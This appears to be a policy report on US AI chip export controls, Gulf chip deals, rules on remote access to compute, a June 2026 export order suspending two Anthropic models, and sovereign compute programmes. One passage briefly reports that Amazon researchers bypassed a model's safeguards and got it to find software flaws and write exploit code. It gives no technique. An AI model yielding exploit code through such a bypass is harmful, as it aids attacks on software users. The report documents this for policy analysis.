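Exports of advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia had needed American licences since 2023, and both countries negotiated over them at the highest level. The American and Emirati governments presented the Abu Dhabi campus during President Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025. Press reports at the time described a preliminary plan to let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. The Emirati company G42 would get a fifth of them, and American companies operating in the UAE would get the rest.

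In return, the UAE agreed to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those it built at home. It also promised to align its national security rules with the American ones and to guard against diversion. Two months earlier, it had announced plans to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. That total covers many industries and may include money that Emirati funds would have invested there anyway, so it isn't the price of the chips.

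The first approvals were much smaller than the reported plan. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or roughly 90,000 H100-equivalents. That is about a third of the 100,000 chips a year G42 would have received under the plan, and less than 0.5% of what Epoch AI expects the finished campus to hold. The department required G42 to meet strict security and reporting conditions.

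Saudi Arabia got an authorisation of the same size at the same time. The buyer was Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Nvidia had announced a first sale of 18,000 chips to Humain in May 2025 and spoken of several hundred thousand over five years. Humain then waited six months for the licence, even though a presidential visit had supported the deal. Saudi Arabia had also promised to invest $600 billion in the United States, and raised the figure to almost $1 trillion in November.

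An authorisation sets a maximum number of chips but doesn't show how many have arrived. In late 2025, Microsoft published separate figures for installed and newly approved compute at its own data centres in the UAE. It had installed the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips under licences from the Biden administration, and in September it had received approval for the equivalent of 60,400 more. That is equivalent to about 7,000 H100 chips installed and 19,000 newly approved. Both figures are far below the hundreds of thousands of chips reported in headlines.

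The UAE controls the land and electricity at the Abu Dhabi campus, but if American companies receive four-fifths of the chips, they will decide, subject to American law, who uses most of the computing power. The US government can also refuse licences for the next generation of chips if it objects to how G42 uses the current one. This may be the strongest control, because the site has to replace its chips every few years.

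The Emirati government still gains a lot. Its own company gets chips that few others outside the United States and China can buy in such numbers, and local institutions get a large source of compute nearby. If relations with Washington worsened, the UAE could threaten to interfere with American companies' machines, though it would then have little hope of buying more.

The agreements also affect countries that aren't party to them. While factories can't make enough chips for everyone, approving a large export to the Gulf may lengthen the wait for buyers in Brazil or Poland. The promise to match Emirati data centres with American ones increases demand further, and the extra compute goes to the United States, which already has the most.

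### American packages for export

President Trump made a more general offer in an executive order he signed on 23 July 2025, which created the American AI Exports Program. Under the program, groups of companies propose complete packages of AI technology for foreign customers. Each package must include chips, cloud services, systems for preparing data, AI models, security measures and applications for a field such as health care or farming. The companies must name the countries they want to sell to and explain who would build, own and run the data centres.

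The Commerce Department and other parts of the government choose among the proposals. The winners can then get loans, loan guarantees, political risk insurance and other help from American agencies. In October 2025 the department asked the public for ideas about the programme, and in March 2026 it invited consortia to apply.

A chosen package still needs any required export licence, because the order requires every package to comply with export controls. The programme is therefore likely to help countries in different ways. In Kenya, where ordinary buyers need no licence but capital is expensive, a cheap American loan might make a data centre possible. In Vietnam the same loan would help little until the bureau approved the chips. In Malaysia a consortium could avoid the licence if an American member owned the chips, which would again favour American ownership.

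The package also limits what the buyer can choose. A ministry may want only chips, so that local engineers can run open-weight models on them, but the subsidised offer may also include an American cloud service and model. This could be convenient for a country with few engineers, but for one trying to build its own industry, it could mean that public loans finance a foreign competitor.

The results so far provide little evidence about the spread of compute, because a data centre takes years to plan and build. A consortium that applied in 2026 is unlikely to have opened one by December. The useful measures will be signed contracts and working chips, especially in countries that could not have paid for them without American help.

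### The tiered review that Washington dropped

In early 2026 the administration considered a published scale of conditions based on order size. According to press reports from March, small orders would have received a light review, while larger ones would have required assurances from the buyer's government. Approval of the largest orders would have depended on foreign investment in American data centres or on security guarantees.

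The bureau withdrew its draft replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule in March. The November rule bases licence requirements on the buyer's country and customers and does not scale them with order size. Washington can still ask for investment in exchange for chips case by case, as it did in the Gulf.

A published scale would have let smaller states look up what an order of 50,000 chips required and decide whether to accept the terms. But a rule that demanded investment in the United States for large orders would also have shut out countries that could afford a data centre at home but not a second one there. In private negotiations, such a country can offer something else, for example minerals, military access or help with an investigation, if it has any of these and the US government wants them.

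### Who can bargain

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are in a very strong position to negotiate for chips. They can pay for data centres while also investing in the United States, and they can supply power quickly. Both are long-standing American security partners with direct access to the president. Qatar and Kuwait have the money for a similar approach on a smaller scale, but few other countries on the licence lists do.

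Singapore has capital and well-run courts, but it is short of land and energy for large data centres. Its strongest bargaining advantage is the help it can give with enforcement. American investigators need company records and customs data from Singapore, and Singapore can reasonably ask for lighter treatment of its companies in return.

Malaysia has more land and power. Its trade minister puts the combined maximum demand of its approved projects at about 23,500 megawatts, nearly five times that of the planned campus in Abu Dhabi. The American companies that have invested in Malaysia would normally be its best allies in Washington, but they can already import chips without a licence, so they have little reason to lobby for their Malaysian competitors. The exemption therefore weakens Malaysia's bargaining position as well as its cloud companies.

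Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil could bargain with access to their large markets. Indonesia can also point to the raid it carried out for the FBI. Brazil has plenty of renewable electricity, but expensive borrowing can cancel out that advantage. Brazil probably also has less data-centre business to lose than Malaysia, and fewer American companies with a reason to speak up for it.

Countries such as Laos, Moldova and Zimbabwe are at the other end. They have been on the older lists for years, they can't offer large investments, and few American companies want to build there. A university in one of them that wants 100 chips has no deal to join, so it must rely on the ordinary licence process. The exporter may decide that such a small order isn't worth an application, and the university then gets no chips even though nobody has refused it a licence.

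Countries on neither list don't have to bargain yet. India, with a large market and many skilled engineers, could probably bargain if it had to, but Kenya would find it harder. The Commerce Secretary can add a country at any time, so a smuggling case involving one company in Nairobi could put every Kenyan buyer in the position Malaysian buyers entered in November 2026.

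## Rules on remote access to chips and models

Export licences control where chips go, but until recently they did little to control who used the chips remotely. In June 2026 the US government ordered an American developer to stop providing its two newest models to foreigners. In November it began to require licences for data centres abroad that rent large amounts of compute to companies from China and other countries under a US arms embargo.

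### When renting was not an export

In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security said in an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its export rules. It reaffirmed this position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The bureau took a similar view of hosted software. A company could run a program on an American server and let foreigners use it, so long as they couldn't download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

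The opinion became much more important once Washington began restricting chip exports to dozens of countries, including Kyrgyzstan, in 2023. A researcher in Bishkek who wanted to buy eight H100s might have waited months for a licence. The same researcher could open a cloud account, rent eight H100s abroad for $2 an hour each, and finish 1,000 chip-hours of work in five days for $2,000. In countries where no large cloud company rented out AI chips, renting abroad was often the only practical option, and under the opinion it required no American licence.

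Data-centre hosts benefited too. A Malaysian operator could buy American chips and rent them to a Chinese company that was not allowed to buy them. In May 2025 the bureau warned that a supplier might need a licence if it knew a data centre would train models for a Chinese company's weapons or military-intelligence work, but the warning did not cover most commercial renting.

The advisory opinion was only the bureau's reading of its own rules, though. It gave foreign customers no right to keep renting, and the bureau could change the rules at any time.

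### Proposals to identify cloud customers

Before it restricted who could rent chips, the US government considered requiring cloud companies to identify their customers, much as banks must. An executive order of January 2021 told the Commerce Department to write such a rule, and another in October 2023 added a duty to report some AI training.

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of each foreign customer and its real owners, and to make their foreign resellers do the same. The companies would also have had to tell the department when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The department could then have banned or restricted accounts linked to particular people or countries.

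President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports. The 2021 order, from Trump's first term, stayed in force. The department does not appear to have issued a final rule, so American cloud companies still have no general duty of this kind.

The proposal had drawbacks and benefits for customers in non-leading states. A start-up in Kinshasa would have needed more documents to open an account than one in Chicago, and might have struggled to get them from a poorly run company register. The US government would also have learned about some foreign developers' training plans. But a government that knows which customer is dangerous can block that customer without restricting others in the same country.

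Richardson and colleagues describe how data-centre operators could help governments by keeping records, checking whether AI companies keep their promises about compute use, and enforcing rules. This would let governments regulate chips that are already installed, which ordinary export controls have trouble reaching.

### How the November control works

The November rule uses export licences to make suppliers and operators do part of this work. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to a company headquartered in an embargoed country or Macau. The bureau decides applications case by case.

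A server maker in Taiwan with an order from a data centre in Thailand has to ask the operator who will use the machines, how much compute each customer will get, and where each customer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters. A Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese. The rule also covers indirect access, so the Chinese company can't avoid it by renting through a Thai reseller.

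Under American export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that something is true, and officials can infer it if a company deliberately avoids finding out. A server maker that asks no questions about an order for 5,000 chips is therefore taking a legal risk. The rule also tells suppliers and data centres to look into a customer's direct and indirect owners, who can be hard to trace when the customer belongs to a chain of holding companies.

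The control still applies after the chips are delivered. If the Thai data centre at first serves only Thai customers and later signs a large Chinese customer, its owner or operator must get a licence for the change. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even to an owner who had no part in the original sale. The usual exception for foreign products with only a small share of American content isn't available.

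Commercial recommender systems are exempt, such as the software a social media company uses to choose which videos to show. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasons that these don't pose the same threat to national security. But a chip used to rank videos can also train a language model, so an operator has to trust the customer's description of its work or find some way to check it.

### What fits under the threshold

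Compute counts as significant above 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. The number is lower for newer chips. About 570 chips would reach the threshold if each had a TPP of just under 21,000, the limit for chips that China can now apply to buy case by case.

The conversion used for Poland's cap shows what this much compute could train in a year at 40% utilisation:

12 million TPP ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations per second = 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP per second

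7.5 × 10^17 × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP

That much compute is enough to train a model with 100 billion parameters on nearly 16 trillion tokens. It is slightly less than half the training compute of GPT-4 and just below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Renting the chips for the year would cost about $13 million at $2 an hour. So a Chinese company can still train a useful model below the threshold.

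The threshold limits inference less than training. If one copy of a trillion-parameter model needs 13 H100s, 760 H100s can run 58 copies. Copies at different sites don't have to communicate, so a Chinese company could rent 700 chips from each of five unconnected operators and serve customers from all of them. Training one model across those sites would be much harder.

The rule adds up compute across linked data centres, meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. An operator therefore can't avoid the threshold just by dividing a customer's chips among its own buildings. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider isolating the machines that serve customers from embargoed countries. Running two separate systems could be expensive for a small operator that would keep only a few customers by doing so.

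It is less clear how to count several small tenants at one site. The bureau's summary refers to compute for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster refers to companies in the plural and to total access at a data centre. If an operator has to add up its tenants' compute, eight Chinese customers with 100 H100s each would put it over the limit. Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and the counting method among the main points for companies to raise in public comments.

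Data centres that were already providing this much compute to such customers before the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. An operator that misses the deadline can "face future export restrictions". That threat is weaker for an operator that already has all the chips it needs, though it too will want newer ones in a few years.

The bureau also makes claims about whether some earlier services for Chinese customers were legal. Morrison Foerster calls these claims contestable, and operators that relied on the 2009 opinion have reason to contest them.

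### A Thai host with Chinese tenants

A hypothetical Thai company has 4,000 H100s. It rents 1,000 to a Chinese AI developer, 500 to a Chinese online shop that uses them only for product recommendations, and 2,500 to customers from Thailand and Japan. If every chip is rented all year at $2 an hour, the company's revenue is $70 million, a quarter of it from the Chinese developer.

The developer's 1,000 chips total 15.8 million TPP, which is over the threshold. The online shop's chips don't require a licence if the shop really uses them for recommendations. The Thai company can apply for a licence for the developer before 17 February, or reduce the developer's share to 750 chips.

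The reduction would cost $4.4 million a year if nobody else rented the other 250 chips. But a developer that needs 1,000 chips for a training run may leave, which would cost the Thai company $17.5 million a year until it found new tenants. It might find them quickly if chips are scarce. A host that built in a remote place specifically for Chinese customers would probably have more trouble finding replacements.

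A neighbouring American-owned data centre would need a licence to serve the same Chinese developer. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) explains that the exemption for companies headquartered in the United States applies to the separate licence requirement for Thailand and four other countries.

The rule does not appear to cover data centres in the United States, because it applies to chips that are exported or transferred abroad. A Chinese company that loses access to chips in Thailand might therefore be able to rent some in Virginia, unless the cloud company or another US rule prevents it. The customer-identification proposal would have covered American data centres. Without it, Thai operators may have to investigate their Chinese customers more thoroughly than American operators do in the United States.

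### A customer in Kinshasa

The headquarters test covers Macau and the arms-embargoed countries in group D:5. This group includes China, but also many countries with no frontier AI industry. At the start of 2025 it included Afghanistan, the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Eritrea, Haiti, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan and Zimbabwe. The list can change, as it did when Nicaragua was added in 2024, so an operator has to check the current version before each transaction.

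A mobile phone company in Kinshasa might want to train a speech model for Lingala and Swahili. It almost certainly couldn't buy H100s, but it could rent 100 of them in Johannesburg. Those chips total 1.6 million TPP, or 13% of the threshold, and would provide about 10^23 FLOP in one month. The data centre wouldn't need a licence to serve this customer alone.

If the company grew and wanted remote access to 1,000 chips, it would face the same test as a Chinese company, even though American restrictions on arms for the Congo are a response to armed conflict there and have little to do with competition over AI. Case-by-case review lets officials take this into account, and it gives the company a better chance of getting remote access than of buying the chips. But few companies in these countries could spend more than $13 million a year on compute, so the formal limit will rarely affect them.

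The operator's caution is a more likely problem. If the data centre in Johannesburg already rents 700 H100s to Chinese tenants and has to count all tenants' chips together, the Congolese company's 100 would push it over the threshold. Even if it can count each tenant separately, an operator may decide that a small customer from an embargoed country isn't worth the legal fees and turn it away, though no official has refused the customer access.

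Basing the test on headquarters also produces some odd results. The Kinshasa branch of a bank headquartered in South Africa isn't covered. A Congolese founder who can afford to move the company's headquarters to Nairobi may escape the test. Vietnamese companies aren't covered because Vietnam isn't under an arms embargo, even though advanced chips going to Vietnam need a licence.

### The June 2026 order on Fable and Mythos

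The American developer Anthropic released two hosted models on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, available only to a small group of trusted partners for finding and fixing security flaws in software.

Three days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence for something the published rules may not mention. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

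The order depended on nationality rather than location, so it would have barred a Kenyan engineer on a work visa in Texas from using Fable, but not an American working in Nairobi. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it disabled both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, and Fable had been deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

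Businesses could lose access even if they weren't Anthropic's direct customers. Many use a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send it requests. Greenberg Traurig warns that a company might not know which model its sales or coding tools use, especially if the tools switch to the newest one automatically. Anthropic's other models kept working, so a prepared customer could switch to the older Claude Opus 4.8.

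#### The security concern and Anthropic's objection

The letter gave no details of the security concern. InfoQ (2026) reports that Amazon's security team had told the White House about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, and that David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote of a "safety issue" that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix soon. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says Amazon researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

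Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and revealed nothing special. In its tests, many weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could identify the same flaws, and every model tested could write the exploit demonstration. Anthropic argued that if every developer had to withdraw products over findings like this, nearly all new frontier releases would stop. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law, with clear and fair rules based on technical facts.

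Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the problem, and the government had given it only verbal evidence. Still, if Anthropic's test results are right, the order did little to keep this ability from foreigners. There is a reasonable case for acting before all the facts are known, since Anthropic itself says Mythos is better at exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. A bypass that exposed those abilities could do a lot of damage in two weeks.

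Export law was poorly suited to that concern, however, because an American criminal could have used the same bypass as a foreign one, and the order's text did not restrict American users. In practice it blocked them too, but only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from other users.

#### Who got access back first

On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed some trusted partners to use Mythos again. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the exemption also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, but that otherwise only approved US institutions could use the model. Fable's ordinary users in every country still had to wait for access.

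The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after a review of the security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic was still talking to the government about Mythos access for its foreign partners.

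*US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and tell the government about malicious activity. Anthropic also offered the government more access to new models before release. Foreign governments had no part in these terms, even though the terms affect when people in their countries can use a model.

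The French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned publicly that European governments couldn't build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Britain had particular reason to be annoyed, because its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before release, but British users lost access along with everyone else.

Woodward and Rogoyski compare the order to American control of GPS. The United States kept the ability to deny satellite navigation in a crisis, which was enough to persuade European allies to pay for their own system, Galileo. The comparison is useful because France worried about losing GPS without the United States having to cut it off. But a navigation system can stay useful for decades, whereas a country that copied Fable would need to start on a better model almost immediately.

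The legal power behind the order remains, because the bureau can still send is-informed letters even though it removed the AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights in November. Woodward and Rogoyski also cite reports that other leading developers have accepted government approval of customers for their most advanced systems. Washington may therefore have a say in foreign customers' access to those systems from the start.

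### Owning, renting and using a hosted model

Suppose a health ministry in Kenya wants an AI assistant for its clinics. It could buy 16 H100s to run a trillion-parameter open-weight model, rent the same chips in another country, or pay for a hosted model. One copy of the open-weight model needs only 13 chips, but servers usually hold eight, so the ministry would need two servers.

Buying 16 chips at an assumed $30,000 each would cost the ministry $480,000, or $120,000 a year over four years. It would also have to pay for servers, electricity, engineers and probably a loan. Renting 16 chips at $2 an hour each would cost about $280,000 a year.

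The cost of a hosted model depends on how much it is used. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so a question of 1,000 tokens with an answer of 500 would cost 2.8 cents. At 10,000 questions a day, the clinics would pay about $102,000 a year. Renting chips to run the open-weight model becomes cheaper at about 27,000 questions a day, if that model is good enough. A cheaper hosted model would raise that threshold.

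| | Buy 16 H100s | Rent 16 H100s abroad | Use Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost at 10,000 questions a day | $120,000 plus servers, power, staff and interest | $280,000 plus staff | $102,000 |
| Time to start | Months, longer with a licence | Days | Minutes |
| How quickly a foreign government can stop it | Usually years, by refusing replacement chips | Days to months | The same day |
| Main legal remedy | Kenyan property law | The rental contract | The service contract, usually with no remedy for a government order |

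The ministry's own chips would keep working if the United States stopped exporting new ones. They would become outdated, and the manufacturer might stop providing software updates and repairs, but clinics would have time to plan. The ministry could also go to a Kenyan court if someone tried to take the chips.

A cloud company can close an account within minutes, whether for an unpaid bill or a legal order. The November rule gives existing services 90 days, enough time for a customer to move its data and look for another site. Cloud contracts commonly excuse a company that stops a service because the law requires it.

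The ministry has the least control when it uses a hosted model. It doesn't have the weights, so it can't move the model to another company. Using several cloud companies wouldn't have helped in June, because Fable disappeared from Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's services too. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that ordinary plans for supplier failure didn't cover this situation, since Anthropic could provide the service but the law didn't allow it.

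American courts probably wouldn't help much in any of these cases, because US law exempts most export-control decisions from the usual court review of agency decisions. The company that needs the licence can appeal within the bureau and may be able to bring a constitutional claim, but its customer in Nairobi has little chance of doing either.

### Wide access that Washington can withdraw

It is largely true that the cloud can widen access to AI while leaving that access revocable. A clinic in a country with no AI chips can use one of the world's best models for less than three cents a question. Building national data centres could not plausibly have given so many people access to Fable within three days of its release.

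Developers and governments also allow such wide use partly because they can withdraw access. When Anthropic improved its filter, it could apply the change to every user at once, which it could not have done with published weights. For similar reasons, the AI Diffusion Rule restricted transfers of closed weights more tightly than hosted use. If hosted models couldn't be withdrawn, fewer countries would probably have access to the best ones.

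Building data centres locally doesn't remove this dependence if an American company operates them. Richardson and colleagues compared American and Chinese operators outside the United States and found 26 countries where all the investment linked to either group was American, and eight where it was all Chinese. Local data centres may give people in those 26 countries faster service and better protection if an undersea cable breaks, but the US government can still give orders to the operators.

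The June order caused limited harm partly because it was short and covered only two models. A Kenyan ministry using Fable for clinic notes, for example, could have switched to Opus and accepted slightly worse notes for 19 days. An order covering every American model would be far more serious, though there is no evidence that the US government plans one. Washington has a strong reason to avoid such an order, because it would also hurt American companies and push their customers towards Chinese models. But the ministry would still have no right to continued service on those grounds.

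The harm from losing access to a model depends on how it is used. A university can easily go three weeks without a chatbot, but a bank that relies on a frontier model to detect cyberattacks might be most vulnerable just when access stops. Even a week's notice would be valuable to the bank. Notice is easy to give when the reason is a trade dispute or a change in licensing policy, but much harder when the reason is a dangerous bypass, because attackers can use the bypass during the notice period.

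## How non-leading states reduce their dependence

A government that fears losing access to foreign chips or models has four main options. It can build compute at home, share compute with other states, buy from China, or run open-weight models. Many governments combine two or more of these and call the result sovereign AI.

Sovereign compute is compute that a state controls legally or operationally, and the degree of control varies a lot. Abu Dhabi's government, for example, has a "Sovereign AI Cloud" with a budget of $3.54 billion, according to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*. The cloud keeps government data inside the emirate. But Oracle, an American company, runs it on more than 4,000 Nvidia chips, so the US government can refuse to license new chips and give orders to Oracle.

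### The Sovereign AI Index

CNAS, a think tank in Washington, keeps an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Its *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) sets three criteria for including a project. The government must have documented its support, for instance in a law, contract or grant agreement, and must contribute something material, such as money, land or computing time. The project must explicitly aim to serve a national interest through domestic AI capacity. It must also meet a minimum size, which for projects with disclosed budgets is $2 million of public money for infrastructure and $250,000 for a model or dataset.

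An infrastructure project counts only if its chips are in the country, or in the region if several states share them, though a foreign company may run them. Speeches, AI regulations and ordinary purchases of commercial AI services don't count.

CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 184 sovereign AI projects in 67 countries, while the index's page gives 185. Infrastructure makes up 59% of them, models 32% and datasets 9%. Governments started 41 of the projects in the first half of 2026 (16 in the Asia-Pacific region, 13 in Europe and 12 elsewhere), and 80% of these were infrastructure projects. India has the most projects, with 11, while 40% of the countries have only one.

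The money is much more concentrated than the projects. The Middle East and East Asia account for over 80% of disclosed investment, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone for nearly two-thirds. CNAS warns that these totals mix announced plans with money that governments have already spent. The project count likewise treats an announced project the same as a working data centre. The rise from a single project in January 2023 is also partly due to the index's rules, which exclude anything older than December 2022 unless it later received new AI investment.

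### Building compute at home

At an assumed price of $30,000, an H100 costs as much as 15,000 hours of rental at $2 an hour. It could run for about 35,000 hours in four years, so buying is cheaper than renting only if the chip is busy more than 43% of the time. Buildings, power and staff raise that figure, to 86% if they double the cost.

A state that owns its computing infrastructure no longer depends on a foreign cloud company, but it still needs replacement chips, repairs and software from abroad. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects in the CNAS index, and the true share may be higher because some entries don't name a chip supplier.

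#### The IndiaAI Mission

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024. NeGD's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Ecosystem with Affordable Compute and Startup Support*, a government release, gives the mission's budget as ₹10,372 crore (about $1.2 billion). Private companies buy and run the chips in the mission's shared pool of compute, and the government pays part of the rent for approved users.

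The number of chips in the programme depends on whether one counts those planned, promised or installed. In February 2026 the government announced 20,000 more GPUs, for a planned total of 58,000, according to Elets eGov. A minister told parliament in March that it had "onboarded" 38,231 (*IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved*, 2026), but onboarding means only that a company has agreed to supply the chips. Inc42's *Over 17K GPUs Installed Under IndiaAI Mission* found about 17,300 in place in mid-2025, when two of the ten selected companies had installed none. Veda.ng cites Economic Times figures on how many chips had users.

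| Stage | GPUs |
|---|---|
| Planned, February 2026 | 58,000 |
| Onboarded, March 2026 | 38,231 |
| Installed, mid-2025 | about 17,300 |
| Assigned to users, out of 33,099 committed | 12,638 |
| In use, out of the same 33,099 | 7,418 |

Commentators sometimes mix these stages up. Rising Kashmir, for instance, writes that more than 58,000 GPUs "now sit in the national pool".

Officials advertise an average price of ₹65 (about $0.74) an hour, which veda.ng points out is close to the price of an entry-level chip. Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI Mission* (2025) gives the subsidised price of an H100 as ₹92 (about $1.05). The lowest bid for an H100 was ₹153, so the government was paying about 40% of that.

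Start-ups, small firms, researchers, universities and government agencies can apply for computing power under the IndiaAI Mission, according to Business Standard (2026). Of the 190 projects approved by March, 78 belonged to government bodies and 46 to start-ups and other small firms. The largest single allocation, 4,096 H100s, went to the start-up Sarvam. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* puts the project's cost at ₹247 crore, or about $28 million. At the monthly bid price of ₹134 per chip-hour, that would pay for 18 million chip-hours, or about six months' use of all 4,096 chips. At 40% utilisation, that is 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly more than the training compute of GPT-4. Sarvam has since released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters.

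Most other users have received far less. *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reports that by August the government had approved 237 projects and 9.3 million GPU-hours, enough to run 38,231 chips for ten days. That total probably excludes model developers such as Sarvam, whose allocation alone was about twice as large.

Only about a fifth of the chips were in use in early 2026. *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (telecomlive, 2026) attributes this to slow installation, slow allocation and users' lack of money. *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that an official said in October that India had too little demand, and that the government would probably encourage the companies to rent their chips to customers anywhere in the world at commercial rates. Chips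 meant to reduce India's dependence on other countries may therefore end up serving foreign customers. If one of those customers is a large Chinese company, the Indian operator may need an American licence under the November rule.

Under new terms for the next 10,000 chips, the government will buy five years of computing time in advance and distribute it to users. This shifts the cost of idle chips, which has so far fallen mainly on the private companies, to taxpayers. If market rents fall by 20% a year, a price fixed at today's level would be about 50% above the average market price over the five years. Bidders may lower their prices to allow for this, and rents may fall more slowly if chips stay scarce.

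India's compute programme gives Indian researchers cheaper compute under Indian law, but the chips still come from abroad. The suppliers Business Standard names (Nvidia, Intel, AMD, Amazon and Google) are all American.

#### A shared cluster in Cape Town

The University of Cape Town is building a cluster for African universities, with a grant of 71 million rand (about $4.2 million) for the equipment. CNAS expects it to have about 100 users in the first year and 300 at five or more institutions by the third. The university hasn't published the number of chips or the rules for sharing them. The whole grant would buy 140 H100s, about 3% of Sarvam's allocation, but the university also has to pay for servers and storage.

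The university will govern the cluster locally, so many projects will not need to rent computing power abroad. But the public funders are British and Canadian, so the universities may have to ask foreign donors again when the chips wear out.

### Pooling compute in the European Union

European governments buy supercomputers together through a joint body called EuroHPC. Its AI factories combine an AI supercomputer with staff who help companies and researchers use it. By October 2025, EuroHPC had chosen 19 AI factories in 16 EU member states. The EU pays up to half the cost of buying and running each AI supercomputer, and the host country and its partners pay the rest. Together, the EU and the participating countries planned to invest about €10 billion in supercomputers and AI factories from 2021 to 2027.

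Some of this capacity is already running. JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany, opened in September 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. The EU and Germany each paid half of its cost of about €500 million. Other projects are at an early stage, such as a $97.1 million factory for health research in Galicia, Spain, which CNAS lists as in development without specifying its chip type or speed.

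European start-ups and small firms can use the factories free of charge for research and innovation. Under the rules EuroHPC introduced in 2025, a beginner can get up to 5,000 GPU-hours within days, and a more experienced company can get up to 50,000. Larger requests go through a fuller review. On H100s, 50,000 hours provide about 7 × 10^22 FLOP, nearly enough to train the 3.8-billion-parameter model used as an example in the European Commission's guidelines.

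EuroHPC had also chosen 13 "antennas", national centres that give local users remote access to an AI factory elsewhere. Malta and Latvia each have one, as do several non-EU countries, including Serbia and the United Kingdom. An antenna costs much less than a supercomputer, but its users depend on a machine in another country and on the rules for sharing it.

The gigafactories are a separate, much larger plan. In 2025 the Commission proposed a €20 billion fund for up to five sites with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Private investors would pay most of the cost. The EU would cover up to 17% of the capital cost of the computing equipment, and host states would at least match that. Public bodies would receive computing time in return, and the owners would sell the rest.

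Companies and governments responded with 76 expressions of interest, proposing to buy at least 3 million chips in total. None of this capacity is operating yet, and a site approved in 2026 would still take years to build. If all five sites were built with chips like those G42 may buy, they would hold about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, roughly half the average held by the five big American owners at the end of 2025.

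The pool makes European users less dependent on American cloud companies, but it still needs American chips. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that President Macron of France wants the EU to apply sovereignty criteria when it selects gigafactories and to prefer European suppliers in public purchasing. These policies could help European operators and software, but no European company could supply half a million comparable chips.

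Pooling resources is harder for states without institutions like the EU's. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from a June 2026 workshop, discusses a "third stack" that would combine open models and varied hardware with the joint purchasing power of many states. Each state would have to accept common standards and trust the others to keep buying together. The US government could weaken the group by offering individual members better terms.

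### Buying from China

A state that buys Chinese chips no longer needs an American export licence for an Nvidia order. But it has to adapt software written for Nvidia chips, and it depends on a Chinese company for repairs and replacements. It also takes a legal risk. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could break American export rules, because Huawei had probably designed or made them with American technology.

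Huawei doesn't publish the number of AI chips it sends abroad, and the best-known cases from 2025 are offers rather than deliveries. In May, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project with 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, but the minister's office withdrew the statement a day later. In July, the press reported that Huawei had offered a few thousand older chips to customers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand but had not completed a sale. For comparison, the American authorisation for G42 that November covered 35,000 much faster chips.

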